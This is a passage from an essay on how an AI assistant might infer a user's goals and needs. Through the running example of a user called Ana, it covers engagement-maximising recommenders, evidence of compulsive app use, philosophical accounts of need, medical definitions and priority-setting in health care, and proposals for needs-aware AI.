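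Moreish content isn't always bad in this model. Suppose videos that grip Ana more are also better, so that v is 2 + p. Her net benefit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls after that. Longer sessions can also be worse for her even when the impulsive side plays no part, as when an app gives her a long series of instructional videos where one short one would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is roughly equally valuable. A company would have to know a lot about its content to be confident that it meets those conditions.

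To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to spend and comparing the answer with how long they actually spend. If Ana wants to watch five videos but watches nine, she has watched four too many, which corresponds to a p of 0.8. This gap is a useful measurement but would be a poor target, because a user who never opens the app has nothing to regret. The model also treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's actual ones. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they are making it.

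*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) assumes instead that people think more about what a film gave them when they rate it than when they choose it. It gives each film a level of enrichment, meaning its value to the viewer, and a level of temptation. Suppose, with made-up weights, that choices depend 30% on enrichment and 70% on temptation, and that the weights are reversed for ratings. A film that scores 6.2 as a choice and 3.8 as a rating must then have an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. If the weights were the same for both, the ratings would add no information. The assumption is plausible, since people usually choose faster than they rate, but the inference depends entirely on it.

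A recommender that offered only enriching films wouldn't work either. One of the three researchers once ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later.

### Evidence that can separate a goal from a pull

A designer who wants to know whether Ana is keen on an app or hooked on it should look for occasions when the two would lead her to act differently. These occasions are rare. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) notes that records of behaviour contain a disproportionate share of fast, emotional reactions. Ana might open the app 26 times in a month and block it once. If a system gave each action equal weight, the block would barely change its estimate of what she wants.

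Ana's request for a block is the best evidence the assistant has. Like the walker's detour, it makes little sense unless she expected to do something later that she didn't want to do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40% of people hooked on an app would ask for a block, and 5% of people keen on it would, perhaps to get through a busy week. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, her request raises the probability that she is hooked from 50% to 89%. A more expensive commitment is stronger evidence, because few people would buy a locked box for their phone unless they had trouble leaving it alone.

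Commitments can go out of date. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that when someone's preferences change because she gives in to temptation, her earlier preferences seem the right ones to judge by. It suggests that the later ones seem right when the change comes from new circumstances, such as illness or parenthood. If Ana has just taken a job that involves making videos, the old block is weak evidence of what she wants now.

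Repeated attempts to stop help distinguish a relapse from a change of mind. Someone who unblocks an app because she has changed her mind will probably leave it unblocked. If Ana has blocked and unblocked it six times since spring, it's more likely that she has two persistent desires and doesn't act on either for long. The attempts also help answer Frankfurt's earlier question of whether she could give up the desire, since she seems to have tried. They are weaker evidence if someone else prompted them, such as a partner who keeps complaining about the videos.

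An assistant can easily ask whether a user regrets something, but the answer is harder to interpret because it depends on when the assistant asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) judges a series of events by whether the person endorses it at some chosen later time, and acknowledges that the result depends on the time chosen. At seven the next morning, Ana may be tired and regret a late night that she will remember fondly in a month. A system might also have talked her out of her regret in the meantime.

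The choices she makes when calm are useful for the same reason that noon was useful in the calculation. Ideally, the assistant would ask her about the coming evening when she was rested and the app was out of reach, then ask again a few days later to see whether her answer had changed.

A user may be unhappy even when there is no such evidence. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) works out how much restraint people need to teach an app what they value. Suppose gripping videos hold Ana for ten minutes and useful ones for four, and she always opens the useful ones. An app that maximises her viewing time will keep recommending the gripping ones until she opens them less than 40% of the time. The stronger their pull, the less likely she is to manage this, so the users with the most reason to be unhappy may leave the least evidence of it.

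If Ana feels guilty about idle amusement, she might block the app, try repeatedly to stop, regret her evenings and calmly refuse the app at noon, even if the evenings were good for her. Together, these four signs seem to make a strong case that she is hooked, but guilt could explain them all. Before treating them as independent evidence, the assistant should look for something that guilt wouldn't explain, such as whether she enjoys the videos while she is watching them.

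### Is there a true self to find?

All this may seem to assume that behind Ana's inconsistent choices there is a consistent Ana who knows what she really wants. The economist Robert Sugden and others deny that psychology gives us any reason to believe in such a person. Imagine a diner who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. He may not be mistaken in either choice, since he knows what cake and fruit are and each appeals to him when he sees it first. In that case there is no mistake to correct that would reveal what he truly prefers, and even careful reasoning might not tell him which to choose.

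Asking may even create the preference. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people rarely have ready-made preferences about unfamiliar matters and form them by reflecting. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. And even if an assistant could work out what a perfectly rational Ana would prefer, Fanciullo points out that getting it might leave the actual Ana indifferent or deeply upset.

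Calm choices don't automatically have authority either. One question in the Pomona notes is whether someone could wish he didn't have a desire and yet be freer if he acted on it. A gay man whose church has taught him to be ashamed seems to be such a person. In his calmest moments he may sincerely want his desires to go away, and it would be terrible if an assistant took this as his real goal and helped him suppress them. Another question in the notes is why anyone should stop at second-order desires. The man might also wish he could stop wanting to be different, and it isn't clear why that third-order desire should count for more or less than the second-order one.

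These are good objections to the idea of a true self, but an assistant doesn't need that idea. Unlike the diner, an addict who has been trying to quit for ten years has a view about which of his desires he should act on. The assistant can recognise this, as a friend could, even if his other preferences are muddled.

It can also give weight to calm choices without supposing that a wiser person makes them. At noon, Ana considers the whole evening and the morning after it, while at eleven at night she considers only the next video. She may also know more at noon about how such evenings usually go. These are ordinary reasons for trusting one decision over another, but they don't always apply. The ashamed man's calm wish probably rests on what his church told him about people like himself, and he might give it up if he met some of them. If Ana's refusals at noon came from guilt that she thought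 silly, they would deserve less weight than her choices in the evening.

Sometimes these reasons will conflict or fail to settle the question, and then Sugden may be right that there is no further fact about what the user prefers. The assistant shouldn't hide this by averaging 2 and −1 and recording that the app is worth 0.5 to Ana. That would describe someone mildly fond of videos, which she isn't on either explanation. The assistant would do better to record both explanations with their probabilities, and accept that it may have to decide about the app without knowing which is true.

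## Inferring goals from needs that rest on no desire

Ana's need for insulin is non-volitional, so her assistant can establish it from her diagnosis and prescriptions without working out how strongly she wants insulin or whether she is glad to want it. These facts are direct evidence about her welfare but, unlike her request for the train, they are not direct evidence about her goals. To infer a goal from them, the assistant must also assume that people generally want to avoid serious harm.

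### How anyone knows what a person needs

McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues that people do not discover their needs by feeling them, the way they feel hunger or cold. The paper quotes several philosophers who think they do. In one example, Al sees a pub on a long country walk and says he needs a drink. He may be right, but what he feels is thirst. If he were taking a medicine that causes thirst as a side effect, he could feel just as thirsty without needing to drink. Pain is different, because nobody can feel pain without being in pain. Needs can also exist without feelings, since trees have needs but feel nothing.

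On McLeod's account, finding out what someone needs is like diagnosing an illness. Al can take his thirst as a sign that he needs a drink, unless he knows of something, such as the medicine, that undermines the inference. The inference also depends on general knowledge that someone once learned from particular cases. Gardeners have seen roses wither without water, and the best explanation is that roses can't flourish without it. Habit can make the reasoning unnecessary. McLeod's example is Bea, who knows she needs oxygen as soon as she is short of breath, but only because she or someone else worked out the connection earlier.

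If this is right, an assistant can sometimes know a user's need before she does. McLeod suggests that the idea of felt needs may appeal to people because it would make each patient the best judge of her own needs, which would help answer the charge of paternalism. He replies that this gives people a motive to believe the idea but no reason to think it true. But he also accepts that in everyday cases the speaker usually knows better than the listener. A doctor can also examine a patient, while Ana's assistant has only her records and what she tells it.

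The assistant also has to know when a need calls for action. Philosophers call a need dispositional if a person must meet it every so often, and occurrent if she must meet it now to avoid harm. Someone who has just had a good night's sleep has a dispositional need for sleep but no occurrent one. Ana doesn't need an injection while she writes her packing list, but she will need many over the next ten days, so the list has to cover the dispositional need.

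### From a need to a goal

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart relied on a similar premise in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He called it a "simple contingent fact" that most people, most of the time, wish to go on living. People could have lacked this wish, but it is so widespread, even among people in terrible misery, that Hart thought we could not make sense of words like "danger", "harm" and "cure" without it.

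Hart included "need" among these words, which seems to conflict with the idea of a need that rests on no desire. But he held that the concept of need depends on what people in general want, so an individual can still need something she doesn't want. Food, for example, is a need even for someone who refuses it. McLeod would probably reject even the general claim, since he thinks plants have needs that don't depend on anyone's wishes. The assistant can use Hart's observation about people without settling this dispute.

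Survival is only part of what people want to protect. In *Value and Healthcare*, Bernard Gert lists five basic harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. He holds that anyone acting rationally avoids these unless they have a reason not to. This claim is partly a definition of acting rationally, so it doesn't show how often people actually avoid these harms. A designer needs evidence about behaviour for that, but Gert's list is a good guide to what counts as serious harm.

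A person who wants to avoid harm will aim to get a particular thing for that reason only if she knows she needs it. Colton observes that people have never thought of much of what they need. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 99% of people who know they need something to avoid serious harm aim to get it. Ana knows she needs insulin, so there is a 99% chance that she aims to get it. But if only 30% of people who are short of vitamin D know that they are, the chance that one of them aims to get more for that reason is about 30%. Meeting either need would do the person good, but with vitamin D the assistant would usually be telling the user something new, not helping with a goal she already has.

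Hunter's theory of wanting in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* requires no such premise. On this view, to want something is simply to need it and lack it, so a dry geranium wants water, and someone short of vitamin D wants it even if she has never heard of it. But Hunter also thinks a person must know about a want to act in light of it. An assistant that accepted the theory would therefore still have to find out what Ana knows and what she is trying to do.

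### People who go without what they need

A hunger striker needs food and refuses it. Hunger strikes aren't very rare. In *Palestine Action detainee rushed to hospital after 58 days of hunger strike*, Padgett quotes the UK's prisons minister as saying that British prisons had averaged more than 200 a year over five years. One of the prisoners in the report had type 1 diabetes and was fasting every other day.

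A hunger striker does not necessarily want to die. His protest pressures others because they know he needs food. *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner Ends Hunger Strike in UK* (Common Dreams) describes a man who stopped after 17 days without food. In hospital, he had faced a choice between treatment and likely death within a day, and the prison's governor had agreed to discuss his conditions. He seems to have wanted to live throughout, but for a time he was willing to risk his life for something else.

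Religious fasting is far more common. Islam exempts sick people from the Ramadan fast, but many people with diabetes keep it anyway. Bouchareb, Chrifou and colleagues (2022), in *I am my own doctor*, cite studies in which between 43% and 80% of people with type 1 diabetes fasted for at least 15 days of the month. In another study they cite, 76% of a high-risk group fasted against medical advice, and those who did were almost four times as likely to have to break their fast because of acute complications.

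Bouchareb and colleagues also held focus groups in the Netherlands with 73 Muslims with diabetes, nearly all of them type 2. Many said that fasting is a sin for anyone whose health it would harm. Those who fasted often trusted their own sense of whether they could manage it, and some thought that fasting purified and healed the body. Those who gave up fasting often did so only after reaching their physical limits. One woman felt so ill an hour before sunset that she just lay down to finish the day's fast. She later regretted it.

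Many of these people, then, did want to avoid serious harm, but they disagreed with their doctors about how likely it was or thought that a religious duty justified some risk. An assistant that inferred their plans from their medical needs would often have been wrong. The premise that people want to avoid serious harm supports the conclusion that a person has a certain goal, but not that this goal will outweigh her others.

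The same is true of many refusals of treatment. A patient may turn down an operation that could prolong her life because it would probably leave her in constant pain. She wants to avoid both death and pain, but avoiding the pain matters more to her. Gert thinks rational people can rank the basic harms differently, within limits, and that the patient's ranking should carry the most weight because she is the one who will suffer the harms.

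The exceptions are concentrated in groups that an assistant can sometimes identify. If a user has said that she keeps Ramadan, the assistant can predict her plans better from the figures for people who fast than from the general rule that people eat when they need to. Nothing Ana has said suggests that she belongs to such a group.

### The missing line on Ana's packing list

Ana may have left insulin off her packing list because it is already handled, perhaps in a kit she takes everywhere. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.90 to this explanation, 0.09 to the possibility that she forgot it, and 0.01 to the possibility that she means to go without it. Her need for insulin doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because she would need it in all three cases.

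Research on diabetes provides a rough check on the two smaller numbers. *Understanding suboptimal insulin use in type 1 and 2 diabetes* (2024) surveyed clinicians about why their patients missed doses. Apart from skipped meals, the clinicians mentioned forgetting most often, and about half or more mentioned being out of the normal routine. In a study from the Al-Jouf region of Saudi Arabia (2023), 169 of 415 patients said they forgot doses every week, and the most common reason patients gave for missing doses was being away from home. A trek takes Ana away from home and out of her routine. But these figures are for single doses, and people surely forget a whole supply much less often.

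Some people with diabetes also skip insulin deliberately, often to lose weight. Anesini, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Insulin Omission (Diabulimia) in Patients with Insulin-Dependent Diabetes*, reviewed 29 studies and found estimates of 20% to 45%. They warn that these may be too high, because some studies didn't ask why people missed doses. *Association Between Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus and Eating Disorders* (2024) pooled several studies and put omission or misuse at 10.3%. Even that is about ten times the 0.01 for Ana, but it includes people who cut or skip only some doses and would probably still pack insulin. Many patients hide the habit out of shame, so the assistant shouldn't conclude from Ana's silence that she takes every dose.

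The assistant can decide what to do without knowing which explanation is right. Suppose that going without insulin on the trek would do Ana 500 units of harm, that reading a line she doesn't need would do her 1 unit of harm by taking up her attention, and that the line would upset her by 50 units if she meant to go without. With a 0.09 chance that she forgot, adding the line prevents an expected 45 units of harm. It also causes an expected 0.9 units from the 0.90 chance that she has already dealt with it, and 0.5 from the 0.01 chance that she meant to go without. The line is worth including unless the chance that she forgot is below about 0.3%. Even if she would remember by herself four times out of five, it would still prevent an expected 9 units of harm.

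Acting on the need without telling Ana would be much worse. Suppose the assistant ordered more insulin and had it delivered to the first mountain hut. Most likely, she would pay for insulin she didn't need. If she had forgotten her own, she might walk past the hut without knowing the parcel was there. If she meant to go without, the assistant would have acted against her decision and given her no chance to explain it.

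Mentioning the kit also gives Ana a chance to reply. If she says it is packed, the assistant can be almost certain that she has handled it, whereas the assistant would learn nothing if it ordered without telling her. The assistant should still be careful about where it mentions the kit. If Ana is sharing the list with other walkers, she may prefer a private note. In the Saudi study, nearly a quarter of the patients who forgot doses said that embarrassment about injecting in public was a reason for missing them.

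### Which food, and whose company

The assistant may know that Ana needs something without knowing what would meet the need. McLeod gives the example of a recurring pain in the knee, which may be a sign that a person needs something but doesn't show whether they need a painkiller, exercises or an operation. Thirst is more informative, because it at least suggests that the person needs something to drink.

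Insulin is unusual in having almost no substitutes, though Ana may still prefer one way of carrying it to another. Food leaves much more room for choice. She will need several thousand calories a day on the trek, and she could get them from porridge, lentils or salami. If she is a vegetarian, a packing list full of salami would provide enough calories, but she wouldn't eat it. The facts about her body determine which options would meet her needs, and her preferences should usually decide among those.

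The assistant can infer too much from the user's preferences, as when it plans for her to live on chocolate for ten days because she likes it, but it can also infer too much from her needs. If it has good evidence that she needs company, it would be absurd to conclude that she needs to spend Saturday with her neighbour, even if the neighbour is free. People don't usually regard their friends as interchangeable, so her preferences may matter even more for company than for food.

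Satisfiers also explain much of the apparent disagreement about what people need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a Bedouin community that claims to need camels with young New Yorkers who claim to need reliable public transport. Camels and public transport may both be satisfiers of the same need, to get about. A system trained mostly on New Yorkers might learn that people need public transport, and would then be of little help to the Bedouin community.

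### Lists of what everyone needs

Ana hasn't told her assistant about most of her needs, so a designer might fill the gap with a list of needs that nearly everyone has. Braybrooke wrote one influential list, and Len Doyal and Ian Gough wrote another. A third comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed to explain motivation.

| List | Needs |
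|---|---|
| Braybrooke | A life-supporting environment; food, water, exercise, rest and whatever else keeps the body intact; companionship; education; social acceptance and recognition; sexual activity; recreation; freedom from harassment |
| Doyal and Gough | Physical health and autonomy, supported by food and water, housing, safe work and surroundings, health care, a secure childhood, close relationships, physical and economic security, education, and safe birth control and child-bearing |
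| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence and relatedness |

Braybrooke compiled his list of needs by considering what people must have to carry out the four social roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. He also compared several existing lists and took many of their common elements. He did not test what happens to people who go without each item. The list includes sexual activity, which a happily celibate user might not consider a need.

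Doyal and Gough argued that people need physical health and autonomy to take part in any form of life without serious impairment. By autonomy they meant the mental competence to deliberate and choose. They used social science to identify the intermediate needs that support health and autonomy, and proposed ways to measure whether people's needs are being met. The intermediate needs are therefore better supported by evidence than Braybrooke's list, but measures that help a government compare populations may reveal little about Ana.

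Self-determination theory has the most direct psychological evidence. According to *Satisfied and Secured* (2025), autonomy in this theory means acting willingly, competence means having opportunities to use and extend one's skills, and relatedness means feeling connected to others, caring for them and being cared for. The theory treats these needs as innate, so a person has them whether or not she wants them. An engineer who merged this list with Doyal and Gough's would have to distinguish the two meanings of autonomy, because someone whose boss dictates her every move may be fully able to deliberate but seldom act willingly.

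*Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* (2023) sets out three tests that a candidate must pass to count as a psychological need. Satisfying it should make people feel better, frustrating it should make them feel worse, and satisfying it over a long period should help them function well. The last test is the most useful for telling a need from a craving. If Ana is hooked on her video app, opening it may please her and losing it may distress her, but years of late nights on it are unlikely to help her function well.

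In *Satisfaction of basic needs mediates relationships between incremental mindsets and well-being* (2024), people whose three needs were better satisfied scored higher on every measure of well-being, although the link between relatedness and one measure of eudaimonic well-being (roughly, living and functioning well) was not statistically significant. These are correlations, so they might arise partly because happier people judge their circumstances more favourably. Such findings may also not apply everywhere. *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing* (2024) proposes a universal theory of well-being but acknowledges that most of the research behind it comes from North America and Europe.

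Even if every item on a list were a universal need, the list could mislead an assistant about one person. Insulin isn't on any of the three lists, though Doyal and Gough's "health care" covers it in general terms. McLeod calls such needs particular, because they come from an individual's body, surroundings or history, and an assistant has to learn about them from that person. A list also doesn't show which needs are already met. Suppose Ana plans to walk alone for ten days. An assistant that checked her plan against self-determination theory might notice that it offers little relatedness and suggest a group tour. But she may already get plenty of company from a crowded office and a large family, and may need the time alone.

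## Why the health-care sense of need does not carry over

The lists of universal needs leave out Ana's insulin, but any hospital could establish that she needs it. Health services developed scales for measuring needs, and published rules for comparing them, to share out treatment among patients. A designer who hopes to borrow this method will find it a poor way to learn what one person is trying to do.

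### How medicine defines a need

*Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* (Solberg, Barra and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard definition of need in health care. Patient p needs treatment T for benefit B if and only if p's health is below some goal level and T would move it towards that goal. The treatment doesn't have to bring the patient up to the goal level. Someone with failing kidneys needs a transplant even if it will leave her less healthy than most people her age.

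Sandman and Hansson (2020), in *An ethics analysis of the rationale for publicly funded plastic surgery*, call the goal the reference level. They define it as acceptable rather than perfect health, judged by how healthy people in that society generally are. Someone above that level may want to be fitter, but on this definition she doesn't need treatment.

The definition has the same form as "A needs X for Y", where X is a treatment and Y is better health. It combines how far the patient is below the reference level with whether anything would help. Gustavsson and Tinghög (2020) separate these in *Needs and cost-effectiveness in health care priority setting*, calling the gap itself a health need and holding that a health-care need arises only if some intervention could reduce the gap. According to HealthKnowledge's *The uses of epidemiology and other methods in defining health service needs*,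 many health economists go further and use the ability to benefit as their working definition of need. Others emphasise severity, meaning the size of the gap. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the UK all use severity to set priorities, though the medical ethicist Niklas Juth says in Uppsala University's *Measuring need, not ranking suffering* (2025) that its moral basis needs clarifying.

### Three patients on one scale

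Suppose, with made-up numbers, that health runs from 0 (death) to 1 (full health) and that the reference level is 1.

| Patient | Health now | Health after treatment | Shortfall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | no treatment exists | 0.9 | 0 |

If need means severity, C ranks first, then A, then B. If it means capacity to benefit, B ranks first and A second, and C has no need, despite being the sickest of the three.

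Neither reading is convincing by itself. A service that always put the sickest first might spend everything on a few patients when others almost as ill could have gained far more from the same money. A service that considered only capacity to benefit would treat a very ill patient and a fairly healthy one as equally needy if they could benefit equally.

A mixed reading considers both shortfall and gain, but someone has to decide how to combine them. Multiplying them gives 0.16 for A, 0.14 for B and 0 for C. Adding them gives 1.0 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.9 for C, which puts C ahead of B although nobody can treat C. A comes first either way, but B would come first if the sum weighted gain three times as heavily as shortfall.

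Who counts as being in need also depends on the reference level. If it were 0.6, B would already have reached it and would have no need, despite having the most to gain. *Challenges for Principles of Need in Health Care* treats such a limit as characteristic of principles of need, which on this view give people a right only to a minimally acceptable or good life or health.

Cases like C's are also rarer in practice than the table suggests. Solberg and colleagues point out that carers can respond in some way to even the most severe condition, for instance by comforting the patient. If comfort raised C's score at all, C would have a need on both readings.

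### Why a formula may not settle the ranking

Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, argues that any reasonable principle of need must combine shortfall and capacity to benefit, and that such a principle is partly indeterminate. Sometimes neither of two patients has the greater need, but their needs aren't equal either.

Herlitz imagines two patients. A woman with a spinal injury will be unable to walk without treatment, which would cure her completely. A man with severe schizophrenia cannot work and finds it very hard to form relationships, and treatment would help him only slightly. Herlitz gives the woman a shortfall of 20 and a capacity to benefit of 20, gives the man 50 and 5, and supposes that the best possible formula makes their needs equal. A second man has the same spinal injury as the woman and also a bruised shoulder, so his shortfall is 20.00001 and his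 need is slightly greater than hers. If her need equals that of the man with schizophrenia, the second man must also have a greater need than the man with schizophrenia. But surely whether a large shortfall matters more than a large benefit can't depend on a bruise. So the first two patients' needs were not equal, although neither seemed greater.

This may be because the needs are "on a par", a fourth relation besides more, less and equal that the philosopher Ruth Chang has defended. Or the word "need" may be vague, as "bald" is when we compare a man who has thick hair on a small part of his head with one who has thin hair on a larger part.

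A defender of formulas could reply that if two needs really were equal, the slightest addition to one should make it the greater, and that this result seems absurd only because nobody could ever know that the needs were exactly equal. That may be right, but a hospital that cannot discover the correct formula is hardly better off than one for which no formula exists.

Herlitz considers three ways for a health service to proceed and finds serious faults in each. It could add a tie-breaker, such as total well-being, but this can make the ranking circular. The woman might rank above the man with schizophrenia because she has more friends who would benefit from her recovery, and he might rank above the man with the bruise because that man is a loner. Yet the man with the bruise has a greater need than the woman. The service could impose a formula, but this would be unfair to patients who always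 lose comparisons that have no right answer. Or it could leave the decision to doctors, but then a patient's treatment would depend on which doctor was on duty and that doctor's prejudices.

An assistant that scored Ana's own needs would run into the same indeterminacy, but it could ask her to choose. Chang suggests that someone torn between careers in law and philosophy can create a reason for one of them by committing to it. When a doctor makes such a commitment on behalf of two patients, the one who loses has grounds for complaint, but if Ana commits her one free hour to fitness instead of sleep, nobody else loses anything.

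### Health needs and medical needs

Even a clear measure of health wouldn't determine what a health service should provide. Davies (2023), in *Medical need and health need*, distinguishes needs that directly concern a person's health from needs that medicine has some role in meeting. In parts of the UK, doctors can "prescribe" help with energy bills to people with certain lung conditions. These patients have a health need for warmth, but someone other than a doctor could arrange it, perhaps better. Davies also discusses an unhappy husband who may have a medical need without a health need, because he finds psychotherapy useful for his marriage but accepts that he isn't ill.

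How many needs count as medical depends on whether medicine must be the only way to meet them, the best way or just a possible way. Davies rejects the strictest version. If crippling shyness isn't a medical need because schools and families could help with it, then by the same reasoning it isn't an educational need because doctors and families could help, and so on until it is nobody's responsibility. The argument for excluding shyness from medicine works only if medicine should always be the last resort, which is doubtful. For example, patients in pain may do much worse if they have to rely on willpower first.

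Davies concludes that it is a political question whether to cover health needs, medical needs or only needs that are both, and that no definition can settle it. A company that builds an assistant has to make a similar decision. If Ana were lonely, her friends could probably do more for her than the assistant, but it could still help her arrange a dinner. The company could not work out from a definition of "need" how far such help should go.

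### Borrowing the concept for Ana

In health care, the purpose of a need is fixed in advance. Ana's doctor already knows that her insulin is meant to protect her health. But when Ana asks for the 6:40, the assistant knows who needs something and what she has asked for, but not what she needs it for. If an engineer set the purpose as "health", the early start would count as a loss of sleep, and seeing her friend might not count at all.

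Medicine's aim is less fixed than this on some accounts of health. Gustavsson and Tinghög describe a holistic theory, on which people are healthy if they can achieve the vital goals they need for minimal happiness. A doctor who accepts this theory has to learn something about each patient's goals. The World Health Organization defines health even more broadly, as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and Gustavsson and Tinghög observe that almost anything could then qualify as a health-care need. A designer could define "health" broadly enough to cover Ana's journey with her friend, but the assistant would then have to find out what Ana's well-being consists in, which was the original problem.

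The clinical concept also exists largely to rank patients when there isn't enough for everyone. *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion* (Barra, Broqvist and colleagues, 2019) reports that Sweden's drug-subsidy agency had been accepting costs of up to about 1,000,000 kronor per quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health or the equivalent) for the most severe conditions, 750,000 for severe ones and 500,000 for moderate ones. Ana's requests don't compete like this. Her insulin matters far more than her train, but that is no reason not to book the train. When her needs do compete, it is usually for her own money or time, and she may spend these on the less serious need if she likes.

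Fairness between patients can require a health service to ignore facts that an assistant needs to know. Sweden's human dignity principle, one of three that its parliament wrote into law, forbids setting priorities by factors like talent, income, social position or age. This is a good rule for choosing between strangers, but an assistant that ignored Ana's income and job could hardly plan her week. The clinical concept would be more useful if two people wanted the last seat on the 6:40 and one of them was going to hospital, though even then it would mainly help whoever was allocating the seats.

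On the capacity-to-benefit reading, a need disappears when nothing can be done about it. C would acquire a need on the day someone discovered a treatment, even though C's condition hadn't changed. Similarly, if a storm stops every train, no seat would get Ana to town, so on this reading she doesn't need one. But she still wants to attend her meeting and see her friend, and the assistant has to remember this to suggest a video call or a later dinner.

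Counting only the goals an assistant can serve would also make it look better than it is. Suppose Ana has ten goals this month and the assistant meets the four it can. It has met 40% of her goals but 100% of the needs it could meet. If it then lost the ability to book trains, the second figure would still be 100%. Ranking by severity avoids this problem in C's case, but only because C is ill; a missed meeting wouldn't register on a scale of health.

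Public bodies decide what level of health is acceptable, and they answer to the public for it. Sandman and Hansson compare two women who suffer equally from uneven breasts. In one case, 40% of women have a similar difference and most of them don't seek treatment, while in the other fewer than 0.5% have one. Sandman and Hansson would give the second woman priority, partly for equality and partly because the public should find the use of its money broadly acceptable. People can dispute such standards. Barra and colleagues describe a Norwegian commission's 2014 proposal to measure severity by the healthy years a patient loses over a whole lifetime, including the past. After a hostile response, a second commission recommended counting only expected future losses. In Germany, courts have treated health as normal functioning since a Prussian ruling of 1898, according to *Evaluation as institution*.

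The company behind Ana's assistant has no such mandate, and a statistical standard would often mislead it. If 40% of users watch as many videos as Ana, her viewing is normal by that standard, but she still asked for the block. A violinist who has practised every day for thirty years plays more than almost anyone, but that doesn't make her playing a problem. Ana could give the assistant a reference level of her own, such as an hour of videos a night, so that it measures her evenings against something she wants.

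Most of what people want from an assistant lies outside the clinical concept of need. Sandman and Hansson hold that someone has no health-care need for surgery if she would simply prefer to look different and her appearance causes her neither suffering nor physical difficulty. This is a reasonable rule for spending public money. Applied to Ana, it would leave only her insulin and perhaps the effect of late nights on her sleep. It would exclude the 6:40, and also the visa for a woman who wants to join her fiancé. These are free volitional needs, and most of an assistant's work is serving the desires behind them. A system designed to promote only Ana's health might even favor her skipping the trek.

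### How much a patient's wishes count

What patients want matters in medicine. Researchers often use a classification by Jonathan Bradshaw, which *Intention as an indicator for subjective need* summarises. A normative need is one an expert identifies by some standard, while a comparative need comes from comparing groups that receive a service. Felt needs are what people want, and expressed needs are what they ask for. An engineer who learned from felt and expressed needs would be learning from something very like preferences, even if the project's documents called them needs.

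Sandman and Hansson hold that a patient's wishes cannot create a health-care need, but that a lack of any concern can remove one. They think it would be strange to claim that a patient has a health-care need if she doesn't regard her condition or its possible consequences as a problem. This seems to conflict with McLeod's view that a hunger striker still needs food. On Sandman and Hansson's account, a man with diabetes who truly didn't mind dying would have no health-care need for insulin, but he would still have a non-volitional need for it in Frankfurt's sense. Both descriptions are useful, because Sandman and Hansson are asking whether a health service has reason to treat him, while Frankfurt's category covers what his body requires whatever he wants. An assistant should record both, because either can change without the other.

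For Sandman and Hansson, too, wanting treatment and suffering without it aren't enough to establish a need. The health service must also have grounds for believing that the condition causes the suffering. Otherwise, patients who describe their suffering vividly would have an advantage over those who don't. Ana's assistant has less reason to demand such evidence, since she isn't competing with anyone for its help.

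Gustavsson and Sandman (2015), in *Health-care needs and shared decision-making in priority-setting*, examine what happens when doctors attend to both needs and desires. They ask whether needs remain objective and keep their moral force, how to compare benefits and rank patients, and what happens to evidence-based medicine. In a hypothetical case, a watchmaker turns down the best-tested drug because it makes her hands shake, and asks for a weaker one. Her need for the weaker drug depends partly on her trade. Trials may show how much it improves an average patient's health but not how much steady hands matter to her, and a hospital that ranks her against other patients has to decide whether steady hands count as a benefit.

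The conflict is sharper when a patient's choice uses resources that others need. In *Caesarean section on maternal request*, a study from Sweden, health professionals noted that caesareans cost more than other births and can delay other people's operations. Many people think equality requires a health service to allocate resources by need, not demand, and this makes it harder for doctors to share the decision with the woman asking. The professionals made these decisions in teams so that the outcome would be less arbitrary.

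Sandman, Gustavsson and Munthe (2016), in *Individual responsibility as ground for priority setting in shared decision-making*, consider Lily, an invented patient with diabetes who won't give up alcohol, sweets or late nights. They accept that patients like her may have good reasons to value other things above health. But if responsibility can affect priority, as they assume for the sake of argument, her choices are a reason to give her health-care needs lower priority when resources are scarce. This reasoning only makes sense when other patients are waiting. If Ana cared more about late nights than about a strict insulin routine, her assistant would have no reason to put less effort into her packing list.

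### The proposal for needs-aware AI

Watkins and Human (2022), in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless want needs to be central to AI, and call for developers to move from "chasing wants" to serving needs. They point out that saying "I need coffee" implies that nothing else will do. Because people use the word "need" to rule out alternatives, whoever defines needs has power over others. In their view, an AI system that determined a patient's needs and how to meet them would have much more power than one that only offered options for care.

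Human and Watkins (2022) describe a need as something intrinsically necessary for the well-being or functioning of a person, an organisation or a society. They distinguish needs from satisfiers, and want developers to use knowledge of needs when they build systems. They also hope that AI will help people work out what they need and check whether those needs are met. They use "measuring needs" to mean making this knowledge usable, which doesn't always require numbers.

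One tool they mention is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the probability that a cause was necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the 6:40 train gets Ana to town by ten on 95% of days and the 7:10 does so on 90%, and that delays to one train don't affect the other. If she took the 6:40 and arrived on time, there is only a 10% chance that the 7:10 would have made her late, so she probably didn't need the earlier train. If she took the 7:10 and was late, there is a 95% chance that the 6:40 would have got her there on time, so it would probably have been sufficient. An assistant could use such figures to notice when a user says she needs something she could do without. But the calculation assumes that Ana's goal is to arrive by ten, which the assistant would have to learn another way.

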